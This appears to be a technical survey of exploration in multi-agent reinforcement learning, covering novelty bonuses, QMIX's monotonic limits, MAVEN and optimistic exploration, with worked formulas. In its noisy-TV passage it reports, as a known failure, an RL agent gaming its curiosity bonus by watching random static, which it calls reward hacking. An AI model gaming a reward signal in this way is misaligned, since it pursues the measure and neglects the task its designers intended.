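# Exploration in multi-agent reinforcement learning: intrinsic rewards and safety

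## Learning with several agents, and how a novelty bonus works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at the same time in one environment. The agents might be robots that share a warehouse floor or the players in a video game. Exploration is the part of learning in which an agent takes actions and visits places when it can't yet predict what will follow. One common way to encourage exploration is to give the agent a reward that the learning system computes for itself.

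### The learning loop and sparse reward

Schäfer (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lays out the standard loop. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action from its policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. This repeats until the episode ends, either at a terminal state or after a fixed number of steps. The agent's objective is the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

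$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives after three steps contributes $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, but the same reward after fifty steps contributes only about 0.05.

The extrinsic reward is the reward that the task itself provides. In many tasks it is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. The player has to climb down a ladder, cross the room to a key (+100), then come back and open a door (+300). Nothing else gives a reward. An agent that presses buttons at random seldom reaches the key, and until it does, every policy it tries gets zero reward, so it has no basis for choosing between them.

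### What changes when there are several agents

In a cooperative multi-agent task, all agents share one reward. In a competitive task, one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed task, each agent has its own reward, which partly agrees and partly conflicts with the others'. The general formal model is the partially observable stochastic game, which gives each agent its own reward function. The special case in which all agents share one reward is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

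"Partially observable" means that each agent sees only its own observation, such as the few metres around a robot, and not the full state. Remembering past observations then helps, so a policy has to map whole histories of observations to actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) gives formulas for how quickly the number of policies grows. Take two agents with two actions and two possible observations each. Over three steps, each agent has 7 possible histories, hence $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies, and the pair has 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, each agent has 31 histories and about 2.1 billion policies, and the pair has about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. Real methods don't enumerate these policies, but solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which in practice means roughly doubly exponential time in the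 worst case.

The number of joint actions also multiplies with each added agent. With five actions each, four agents have $5^4 = 625$ joint actions and eight agents have 390,625. Schäfer's example is a warehouse with twelve robots and six actions per robot, which gives 2,176,782,336 joint actions at every step. Letting each robot choose its own action avoids having to handle all these joint actions directly, but the right combination still has to occur.

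Suppose two agents get a reward only when each is in a particular place at the same time, and each is in its place 1% of the time, independently of the other. Both are then in place once in 10,000 steps. If the reward also required a third such agent, all three would be in place once in a million steps. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) calls tasks like this, where partial coordination yields no feedback, tightly coupled. An agent that did its part correctly gets the same zero reward as one that did nothing.

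Hao and colleagues describe a small task in which agents must also happen to coordinate in the right order. Two agents must get through a door into the right-hand room, and the door stays open only while someone stands on one of two switches. One agent has to stand on the first switch while the other goes through, and the second agent then has to stand on the switch on the far side while the first follows. An agent exploring alone can stand on a switch for a long time without learning anything from it.

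The partner is also learning, and because it is part of the agent's environment, that environment keeps changing. This problem is called non-stationarity. Suppose success in the door task gives a reward of 10. Early in training, the partner completes its half 2% of the time, so holding the switch has an expected reward of about 0.2. Later, the partner completes its half 80% of the time and the expected reward rises to 8, even though the room hasn't changed. An agent that concluded early on that the switch was worthless was right at the time, but it now has to try the switch again to learn its new value.

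The simplest response is to ignore this problem and let each agent learn independently, which Schäfer notes can be surprisingly competitive. The most common response is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training may use the full state and all agents' observations and actions, but each finished policy may use only what its own agent observes. Many algorithms do this through the critic, a network that estimates expected return and is needed only during training. A centralised critic can take in all agents' observations, so its estimate can account for what the partner was doing when the switch led to a reward, while the policy it helps to train still runs on local observations. An exploration bonus is also used only during training, so it too may draw on information that no agent will have later.

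### The combined objective

The usual recipe adds the bonus, or intrinsic reward, to the extrinsic reward, with a weight $\beta$:

$$r_t = r^{\text{ext}}_t + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}_t$$

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives this form for single agents. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, give the conventional team version, $J_{\text{ext}} + \beta J_{\text{int}}$, where the first term is the expected return from the shared team reward and the second adds up the individual agents' intrinsic returns. The learning algorithm needs no change, which explains much of the method's popularity, though a badly chosen $\beta$ can make the bonus conflict with the task.

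We still need to define $r^{\text{int}}$, which should be high where the agent has little experience and fall as experience accumulates. Researchers have measured experience in many ways, and most of the differences in how much computation the methods need and how they fail come from that choice.

### Visit counts

The most direct measure is to count. Let $N(s)$ be the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, and pay

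$$\beta \, r^{\text{int}}(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The bonus is $\beta$ on the first visit and $\beta/10$ on the hundredth. The uncertainty in an average of $N$ samples also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* that this rule comes close to the best possible balance between exploring and exploiting in environments small enough for a table, even when transitions are highly random.

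For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and an agent can visit two rooms. The left room is familiar and gives a reward of 0.05 per visit. The right room is new and has given no reward so far. The first visit to the right room gives a bonus of 0.1, which is more than 0.05. On the fourth visit the bonus has dropped to 0.05, equal to the left room's reward. By the hundredth it is 0.01, and the agent has no reason to return unless it has found a reward there.

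Counting takes very little computation, but it only works when states recur. With camera images or continuous positions, most states occur at most once, so nearly every count is 1 and the bonus is almost the same everywhere. Coarser bins help, and some methods use hash functions to put similar states in the same bin, but the designer then has to decide which states are similar. The table also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents on a 10-by-10 grid have $100^4$, or 100 million, joint positions.

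A count can also either cover all of training (a lifetime count) or restart from zero in each episode (an episodic count). Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, explain that this choice matters when each episode has a newly generated maze, because what the agent saw in earlier mazes is little help in judging which corridors are new in the current one. The same choice comes up for every measure that follows.

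### Pseudo-counts

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) showed how to compute something like a visit count for states that never repeat exactly. The method starts from a density model, which learns to assign a probability to each state the agent might see. Let $\rho(s)$ be the probability the model assigns to $s$, and let $\rho'(s)$ be the probability it would assign after training on $s$ once more. This extra training barely changes the probability of a familiar state but changes that of an unfamiliar one a lot.

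To turn this into a count, suppose the model behaves as if it had seen $s$ on $\hat N$ occasions out of $\hat n$. Then

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

These are two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N(s) = \frac{\rho(s)\,(1-\rho'(s))}{\rho'(s)-\rho(s)}$$

If a state occurred exactly twice in ten observations and the model tracks frequencies, then $\rho = 2/10$ and $\rho' = 3/11$, and the formula returns the true count, 2. A state the agent has never seen, but which looks a little like others, might have $\rho = 0.001$ rising to $\rho' = 0.011$. Its pseudo-count is about 0.1 and its bonus, $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, is about 3.2. A familiar state with $\rho = 0.10$ rising to $\rho' = 0.11$ has a pseudo-count of 8.9 and a bonus of about 0.34. Implementations often use an approximation that *Intrinsically-Motivated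 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also gives, $\hat N \approx (e^{PG}-1)^{-1}$, where the prediction gain $PG$ is $\log\rho' - \log\rho$. For the familiar state, it returns 10 instead of 8.9.

The method needs a density model that is "learning-positive", meaning that seeing a state never makes that state less probable under the model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the original simple model with an image-generating neural network called PixelCNN, adds that the theory requires the model's learning rate to decay over time. The thousandth observation should shift a frequency less than the tenth, and if a network kept reacting equally strongly to each new image, its pseudo-counts would stop growing. Another drawback is that the density model has to be trained alongside the policy. Fang and colleagues also object that the link to true counts rests on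 strong assumptions, including a stable distribution of states. That distribution shifts while an agent is learning, and it is even less stable when several agents learn together. Aydeniz and colleagues give this as a reason why density-based estimators become unstable over joint observations.

### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Another approach is to train a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and use the size of its error as the bonus. The error is small in states the agent has visited often, because the model has had more training data from them.

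Predicting every pixel of an image is wasteful, since most pixels have nothing to do with the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) therefore proposed the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which makes its predictions in a space of learned features:

1. An encoder turns each state $s$ into a short list of features, $\phi(s)$.
2. An inverse model looks at $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$ and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training it pushes the encoder to keep whatever depends on the agent's actions and gives it no reason to keep anything else.
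3. A forward model takes $\phi(s_t)$ and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
4. The bonus is the squared error, $\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$.

This method needs no counting and works with images, but it requires an encoder and two predictive models, all of which train throughout. A well-known weakness is that some things stay unpredictable however long the agent practises. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem back to the earliest work on curiosity, by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

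The standard illustration is a television that shows random static. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds one into a grid world. Each visit to a noisy cell shows 200 pixels, each set to black or white by a fair coin toss. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which is always off by 0.5, so the total error is $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$. Training cannot lower this error. In an ordinary cell the picture is always the same, and the error can fall towards zero. So as the agent learns about the rest of the world, the bonus for watching static grows relative to the bonus elsewhere. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the result as reward hacking, because watching the TV maximises the total reward the agent receives but yields no valuable information.

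The *Curiosity-Critic* experiment used a grid of 900 cells, 450 of them deterministic. The score was the model's remaining error on those 450 cells after 35,000 steps (lower is better, five runs per method). A bonus for raw prediction error ended at 7.11, which matches the noise floor, so the model seems to have learned almost nothing about the deterministic cells. Schmidhuber's own remedy, which rewards learning progress (the fall in error instead of its size), ended at 2.94. An agent that wandered at random did better than either, ending at 2.35. The grid is small enough to allow about 39 visits per cell, which favors random wandering, but the result still shows that a bonus can keep an agent from getting stuck at the TV without making it explore well.

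*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a TV into a three-dimensional maze and let the agent change the channel. This is the hard case for the Curiosity Module because the picture depends on the agent's actions, so the features have to keep it. The encoder can drop static that runs by itself, since it doesn't help the inverse model infer the agent's action. The TV drastically slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics and random features, although some agents settled on the real goal if the run was long enough.

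According to the same study, prediction error can also persist in an environment that isn't random, if the model is too weak or the agent can't see everything relevant. This matters more for teams than the noisy TV does. A teammate's next move depends on observations the agent doesn't share and on a policy that changes during training, so by the same reasoning it stays hard to predict. An agent with a prediction-error bonus could therefore collect a large bonus by watching a teammate.

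### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, kept the prediction error and changed the thing to predict. Their method, usually shortened to RND, uses two neural networks. The target network $f$ gets random weights at the start and never changes. The predictor network $\hat f$ trains, on the observations the agent collects, to reproduce the target's output. The bonus for an observation $x$ is the gap that remains:

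$$r^{\text{int}}(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The target's output is arbitrary, as long as the predictor can learn it for observations it has seen and will get it wrong for others.

A prediction can fail because there is too little data, the answer is random, the model lacks the information or capacity to get it right, or the optimiser fails to find the solution. Only too little data indicates novelty. The method uses a fixed target, which always gives the same output for the same observation, so the answer isn't random. A suitably designed predictor also has the information and capacity to match the target. The remaining errors come from too little data or from the optimiser.

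The novelty bonus would disappear everywhere if the predictor learned to match the target perfectly, even on unfamiliar inputs. Burda and colleagues tested for this on handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed, and measured the error on unseen images of the other digit. The error fell steadily as that digit's share of the training set grew, so predictors trained in the ordinary way still made larger errors on digits they had seen less often.

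RND adds one pass through a small network per observation, plus the predictor's training. The frozen target can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, so the system shifts and rescales observations and clips them to the range from −5 to 5. It also divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much intrinsic returns vary. Burda and colleagues continued the intrinsic return past "game over" but ended the extrinsic return there. An agent that dies then loses only the time it takes to get back, so it takes more risks. Because returns add up, the algorithm can estimate the value of each stream separately and sum the two.

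Their main result was on Montezuma's Revenge. With no extrinsic reward, the agent consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run reached 21. With both the extrinsic reward and the novelty bonus, the best agent often found 22. The best earlier methods without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half of the rooms. The method was slow, with most runs taking 1.97 billion frames.

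The size of RND's bonus has no clear meaning. Fang and colleagues object that it is an unnormalised distance whose rate of decay depends on the details of network training. Their 2025 successor makes the target noisy, so that each time the agent visits $s$, the target output is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ visits, the best possible predictor outputs the average of the $n$ draws, and the expected squared distance of that average from $\mu(s)$ is $\sigma^2/n$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, this is 1 after the first visit and 0.01 after the hundredth. A bonus based on the predictor's squared distance from $\mu(s)$ therefore tracks $1/n$, apart from an extra term for how far the real predictor lags behind the ideal one. With $\sigma^2$ near zero, the method reduces to RND.

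### State entropy from nearest neighbours

Another family aims to spread the agent's visits as evenly as possible over the states it can reach, which is to say, to maximise the entropy of its state distribution. Estimating entropy directly is hard, but distances give a workable stand-in: where observations lie far apart, the agent has been seldom. Aydeniz and colleagues use this version for each agent:

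$$r^{\text{int}} = \log(d_k + 1)$$

The system stores the agent's observations from the current episode, computes the distance from the new observation to each stored one, and takes the $k$-th smallest distance as $d_k$. If $k = 3$ and the three closest observations are at distances 0, 0.2 and 0.5, the bonus is $\log(1 + 0.5) \approx 0.41$. In a new part of the map, where the third-closest observation is at distance 4, the bonus is $\log(1 + 4) \approx 1.61$.

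No model needs training, at least when observations are short lists of numbers. For images, a common approach is to pass them through a fixed random encoder first. The method needs memory to store observations, and at each step it compares the current one with all of them. The distance it measures can be misleading. Two spots on either side of a wall may be one unit apart on the map but thirty steps apart on foot, and the bonus reflects only the one unit. Pure noise also creates distance. Two frames of the 200-pixel static differ in about 100 pixels, a distance of about 10, so an agent standing still in front of the screen collects roughly $\log 11 \approx 2.4$ per step. For teams, Aydeniz and colleagues note that distance-based estimates lose accuracy as each added agent enlarges the joint observation, and that learned encoders are hard to keep accurate while every agent's policy is changing.

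### Successor distance

The wall example suggests measuring distance in travel time instead. But travel time in a random world has no single value, and the obvious ways to define it as a distance break the triangle inequality. This rule says that the distance from $a$ to $c$ can't be greater than the distance from $a$ to $b$ plus the distance from $b$ to $c$. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found a definition that satisfies the rule in *Learning Temporal Distances*.

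Start at state $x$, follow the policy $\pi$, and stop at a random moment, where each further step is less likely by the factor $\gamma$. The probability of stopping at $y$ is

$$p^\pi_\gamma(y \mid x) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, p^\pi(s_k = y \mid s_0 = x)$$

The successor distance compares this with the probability of stopping at $y$ after starting there:

$$d^\pi_{\text{SD}}(x,y) = \log \frac{p^\pi_\gamma(y \mid y)}{p^\pi_\gamma(y \mid x)}$$

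The numerator makes the distance from a state to itself zero. The distance between two states can depend on the direction of travel, which suits an environment where sliding down a hill is easier than climbing it.

If the agent always reaches $y$ after exactly $H$ steps and can then stay there, $p_\gamma(y \mid y) = 1$ and $p_\gamma(y \mid x) = \gamma^H$, so the successor distance is $H \log(1/\gamma)$, which is proportional to the number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance is 1.05 for ten steps and 2.11 for twenty. When travel time varies, short trips count for more than they would in a plain average. If the agent needs 2 steps half the time and 20 steps the other half, the average is 11 steps, but the successor distance is 0.76, the same as for a trip that always takes about 7 steps.

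Jiang and colleagues turned this into a bonus. A network learns $d$ from pairs of states: a state from the agent's own trajectory, together with one that came a random number of steps later. Training teaches the network to score such true pairs above mismatched ones. The score has the form $c(y) - d(x,y)$, where $c(y)$ absorbs how common $y$ is in general, and after training the system throws $c$ away and keeps $d$. The bonus is the distance from the closest state so far in the episode:

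$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \min_{k<t} d(s_k, s_t)$$

Returning to any earlier spot therefore earns nothing. Jiang and colleagues tried softer versions, such as the average over the ten nearest states, but the plain minimum did best.

They compared the method with seven others on eight hard tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small generated mazes with keys, doors and obstacles. On the hardest task, where the key is inside a box and a ball blocks the door, the method came near the optimum within 20 million steps and was twice as sample-efficient as NovelD, the best of the other seven. RND was almost useless here, possibly because lifetime novelty is a poor guide to a maze that is new every episode.

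The method requires a distance network and an episodic memory. The distances also depend on the agent's policy, so early in training they reflect how an unskilled agent moves around. In a team, they depend on the partner's behavior as well. While nobody holds the switch, the agent cannot reach the far side of the door, so the network has no examples from which to learn the distance to it.

### Which measures resist noise

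*BAMDP Shaping* distinguishes a TV that flips at random among a few preset pictures from one that never shows the same picture twice. The definitions above imply quite different behaviour for the two.

| Measure | A few pictures in random order | A new random picture every time |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | fades as the counts rise | never fades |
| Pseudo-counts | fades | depends on whether the density model lumps noisy frames together |
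| Prediction error, raw observations | never fades | never fades |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | fades, unless the agent controls the channel | fades, unless the agent controls the channel |
| Random network distillation | fades | fades only as far as the predictor generalises across frames |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | fades once the memory holds enough copies | never fades |
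| Learned successor distance | fades | stays small if the network disregards the noise |

The condition in the last cell matters because the method's resistance to static has to come from learning. Static doesn't help the network tell which frames followed which, so training doesn't reward encoding it. Jiang and colleagues attribute the resistance to the fact that temporal distance doesn't depend on how the state is represented, but applied literally to raw frames, the formula gives the opposite result. The agent has almost no chance of reaching a specific frame of 200 random pixels, so that frame's exact distance would exceed 130, against about 2 for a walk of twenty steps.

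Jiang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 to every observation in MiniGrid, so that no two states were identical. NovelD, which gives a bonus only for the first visit to a state within an episode, failed completely because every visit now looked like a first visit. Two methods that compare states by learned similarity still worked reasonably well, and successor distance did best. This contradicts the survey by Hao and colleagues, which rates NovelD highly for handling noise. The experiment seems the better guide, at least for noise that covers the whole observation, which is a harder test than a single noisy screen in the corner of a maze.

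Hao and colleagues describe another defence, which trains several forward models and rewards the agent when their predictions disagree. On an unfamiliar transition, the predictions differ. On static, the models all end up predicting the same average, so the bonus disappears even though every model is still wrong. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train several models.

### From the early methods to current practice

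Pseudo-counts (2016), the Curiosity Module (2017) and RND (2018) were developed when researchers were first adding exploration bonuses to deep networks, usually testing them on Atari games. A game like Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every episode, which suits lifetime novelty. Once researchers moved to environments that change between episodes, they relied more on episodic bonuses. RND is now used mostly as a component of other methods. NovelD rewards an increase in the RND bonus from one state to the next, and Never Give Up multiplies an episodic nearest-neighbour bonus by an RND term.

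The multi-agent work of 2026 draws on the distance-based measures. Aydeniz and colleagues use nearest-neighbour entropy on each agent's own observations, both as the baseline and as a component that improves their team-level reward. Son and colleagues use successor distance with the same minimum over the episode's memory. Because the joint state space is too large, they train a separate distance network for each agent on that agent's own state. They accept that agents exploring individually can disrupt coordination the team has already learned.

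## Random actions, joint plans and optimism

An agent can also explore without any measure of novelty, by taking some of its actions at random. Many algorithms add this to Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, as Amato sets out, the estimate moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the latest evidence:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

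An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would learn little about the other actions. Hao and colleagues describe the standard remedies. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes the highest-valued action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks from all its actions at random. With three actions and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it takes the highest-valued action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Boltzmann exploration makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, so the agent tries a close second more often than an action with a much lower estimate. If there are two actions with estimates of 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time at temperature $\tau = 1$ and 99% of the time at $\tau = 0.2$. Algorithms that train a policy directly often add the policy's entropy to the objective, which keeps the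 policy from settling on one action too early.

All of this takes almost no computation. But each agent in a team chooses its random actions separately, so a change that needs two agents at the same time rarely happens by chance.

### What a random partner teaches

Several agents acting randomly at once can do damage, and their randomness also distorts what each agent learns about its own actions. *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a version of this problem with a one-step game. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the reward in the table.

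| | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **C** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best result is 10.4, when both agents choose A. But if the partner chooses at random, A earns $(10.4 + 0 + 10)/3 = 6.8$ on average, B earns 6.67 and C earns 10. Two agents that each learn only from their own actions and rewards therefore both move to C, and the pair earns 10 instead of 10.4.

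This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines it as agents converging to a suboptimal joint policy because they overfit to the suboptimal behaviour of others. Choosing C is a sensible response to a partner who acts at random, but the partner stops acting at random once training ends.

A little randomness in the partner's actions is enough to make action A a worse choice than C. Compared with C, A gives a reward 0.4 higher when the partner chooses A and 10 lower when the partner chooses B, so A is better only if the partner chooses A more than 25 times as often as B. Even a partner that already prefers A will choose B too often if it explores with $\varepsilon$ above about 0.11.

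### QMIX and its single ranking

Centralised training could avoid this problem by learning a value for each joint action rather than for each agent's action separately. A table for this game would have nine entries, and A with A would stand out at 10.4. But for the warehouse with twelve robots, the table would need about 2.2 billion entries per state.

QMIX, a widely used algorithm from 2018, is a compromise. Each agent $i$ has its own utility $q_i$ for each of its actions, and a mixing network combines the utilities of the chosen actions into one team value, $Q_{tot}$. The weights of the mixing network can't be negative, so

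$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial q_i} \ge 0$$

Raising one agent's utility therefore never lowers the team's value. If every agent picks the action with its own highest utility, the resulting joint action has the highest $Q_{tot}$. The twelve robots together need to compare only 72 utilities, and after training each robot can compare its own without the others. An older, related method, the value decomposition network (VDN), adds the utilities.

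The price is that each agent has one ranking of its actions, whatever its partner does. The game above has no such ranking, because A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B. Mahajan and colleagues call value functions like this nonmonotonic. They trained QMIX on the game with every joint action appearing equally often, and it learned these values:

| | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: C |
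|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6.08 | 6.08 | 8.95 |
| **B** | 6.00 | 5.99 | 8.87 |
| **C** | 8.99 | 8.99 | 11.87 |

QMIX puts A with A at 6.08 instead of 10.4, and it chooses C with C, which it overestimates at 11.87.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Mahajan and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect by comparing two ways of fitting the rewards under the monotonic constraint. The first keeps A with A at 10.4 but has to set the other eight entries to 7.5, for a total squared error of 150. The second gives A with A and the two zero entries a value of 3.47 and fits the other six entries exactly, for an error of 72. Training minimises squared error, so it favours the second fit. By this comparison, the reward for A with A would have to exceed 15 for the first fit to have the lower error.

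The comparison also depends on how often each joint action occurs in the data. If A with A made up more than about 36% of the data, and the other eight joint actions shared the rest equally, the fit that keeps 10.4 would have the smaller error. Uniformly random actions produce A with A only 11% of the time.

That helps explain their other theorem, which shows that under ε-greedy exploration, raising QMIX's exploration rate lowers its probability of learning the best action within a fixed number of steps. The result is surprising because more exploration usually helps a single agent recover from a bad early policy. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because the two theorems should agree on how large an advantage QMIX can miss with uniform data, but the printed bound in the ε-greedy theorem is more than three times larger.

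### MAVEN: one random choice for the whole team

MAVEN, short for multi-agent variational exploration, keeps the monotonic values but learns a whole collection of them. An episode runs as follows:

1. A small network looks at the initial state and draws a number $z$, the shared latent variable. In the experiments, $z$ had 16 possible values.
2. All agents receive the same $z$ and keep it until the episode ends. It changes how they compute their utilities, so each value of $z$ can produce a different joint behaviour.
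3. Q-learning updates the utilities and the mixing network for that $z$.
4. A separate update makes the first network more likely to draw values of $z$ that led to a high total reward.

The agents can now deviate from their usual actions together. Under one value of $z$, both might choose A for a whole episode, which would almost never happen if each chose randomly and independently at every step. Mahajan and colleagues call this committed exploration. Each mode is still a monotonic approximation, but a mode in which both agents play A collects mostly data on that joint action.

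Nothing so far prevents all 16 values from producing the same behaviour. MAVEN therefore adds a term for the mutual information between $z$ and the trajectory $\tau$, meaning the sequence of states and actions in the episode:

$$I(z;\tau) = H(z) - H(z \mid \tau) \;\ge\; H(z) + \mathbb{E}\,[\log q(z \mid \tau)]$$

Here $H(z)$ is the entropy of $z$, or how uncertain its value is in advance, and $H(z \mid \tau)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the episode. The exact quantity is intractable to compute, so another network, $q$, predicts $z$ from the trajectory. Training maximises the right-hand side, which rises as the modes become easier to tell apart. If all 16 values are equally likely, $H(z) = \log 16 \approx 2.77$. When every mode looks the same, $q$ can do no better than assign 1/16 to each value, and the right-hand side is zero. When $q$ gives the correct value a probability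 of one half, it is $2.77 - 0.69 = 2.08$.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this on a ten-step matrix game. The first step has a nonmonotonic payoff matrix, and a reward of zero ends the episode. The best policy earns 13, which requires the right joint choice at both the beginning and the end. In 20 runs of 100,000 steps, QMIX got stuck at a median return of 10, while MAVEN reached 13.

They also used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. MAVEN substantially outperformed QMIX and three other algorithms on two maps rated "super hard", including one where six units face 24 enemies in a corridor. On easier maps it performed about as well as QMIX. A custom map showed more directly what the shared variable adds. Two soldiers could reach an enemy through a short or a long corridor, and the short one closed after 5 million steps. MAVEN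 quickly switched to the long corridor, while QMIX never recovered.

On another corridor map, results were worse when $z$ came from a fixed uniform distribution instead of a learned one, and worse again without the mutual-information term. So the learned choice of $z$ and the diversity encouraged by the mutual-information term both seem to help more than a shared random number alone. MAVEN's agents still need $z$ after training, so they must agree on its value at the start of each episode before they act separately.

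### Optimism about teammates

MAVEN's results date from 2019, and shared latent variables are now one approach among many. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Yoon and Kim, 2026) describes bonuses for individual agents as the dominant framework, because they are general and fit easily into standard policy-gradient algorithms. More recently, researchers have also tried to remedy relative overgeneralisation by judging an action on how well it can turn out when teammates cooperate.

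Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a harsher payoff matrix in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents choose from three actions each, and both get 8 if they both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. With a partner that acts uniformly at random, the first action averages −5.3 and each of the others averages −4. QMIX estimates the value of the best joint action at −7.76 instead of 8, and chooses a joint action that gives 0.

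People usually blame the monotonic constraint for this. Zhang and colleagues argue that rare sampling is also at fault, because exploration acts as a hidden weight in the training loss:

$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi(\mathbf{a})\,\bigl[Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a}) - y(\mathbf{a})\bigr]^2$$

The factor $\pi(\mathbf{a})$ is the probability that the agents try joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and $y(\mathbf{a})$ is the return that the value estimate is trained to match. If the agents rarely try the best joint action, an error in its estimated value hardly affects the loss. This is the same effect as the 36% threshold above.

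Their method gives each agent an extra network that makes optimistic estimates of the return from each action. An estimate rises when a return exceeds it and, in the idealised version, never falls. Suppose the estimate for the first action starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each higher return. Rewards of −12 leave it unchanged, and after ten rewards of 8 it reaches 5.2. When ε-greedy exploration calls for a random action, the agent is more likely to pick one with a high optimistic estimate. It still uses the ordinary values to choose all other actions. With this change, QMIX valued the best joint action at 7.8.

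The method also worked in a hunting game where two predators earn 10 if they strike together but lose 4 if only one strikes. With ordinary ε-greedy exploration, noisy value estimates or a curiosity bonus, QMIX learned to do nothing and got a return of 0. Only the optimistic version learned to hunt. On six StarCraft maps, it matched or beat QTRAN and two weighted versions of QMIX, and it usually learned faster. Zhang and colleagues didn't run MAVEN, and MAVEN's main StarCraft results come from other maps, so it isn't clear which method explores better.

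The idealised rule overestimates actions whose returns depend on luck. An action that returns 20 or 0 on a coin toss would get an optimistic estimate near 20, ahead of an action that always returns 12. Zhang and colleagues soften the rule by giving low returns a little weight. Because the estimates only guide exploration, such a mistake should mainly lead to wasted attempts.

Zhao and colleagues build optimism into policy-gradient methods instead. These methods adjust the policy according to each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. Zhao and colleagues set negative advantages to zero, so a teammate's mistake doesn't push an agent away from an action that could work. Their method beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks, including simulated robots and a cooperative cooking game, and matched them on the other six.

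Agents can also explore jointly without an explicit strategy for doing so. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), agents learned to reach a goal using contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs of examples from mismatched ones. They explored together with little guidance. In the same comparison, standard multi-agent algorithms with conventional exploration mechanisms added never succeeded. The result suggests that what agents learn to represent can matter as much as how they randomise their actions.

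### Optimism against an opponent

Optimism has a longer history in single-agent learning, where it concerns what the agent doesn't know yet. The principle is to treat an uncertain action as though it were as good as the evidence allows. Hao and colleagues give the classic rule, the upper confidence bound, for choosing among actions:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(a) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln k}{2N(a)}} \,\right]$$

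$N(a)$ counts how many times the agent has taken the action, and $k$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.05$, an action gets an extra 0.5 after six tries and 0.05 after 600. The agent either finds that the action is good or learns enough to stop trying it.

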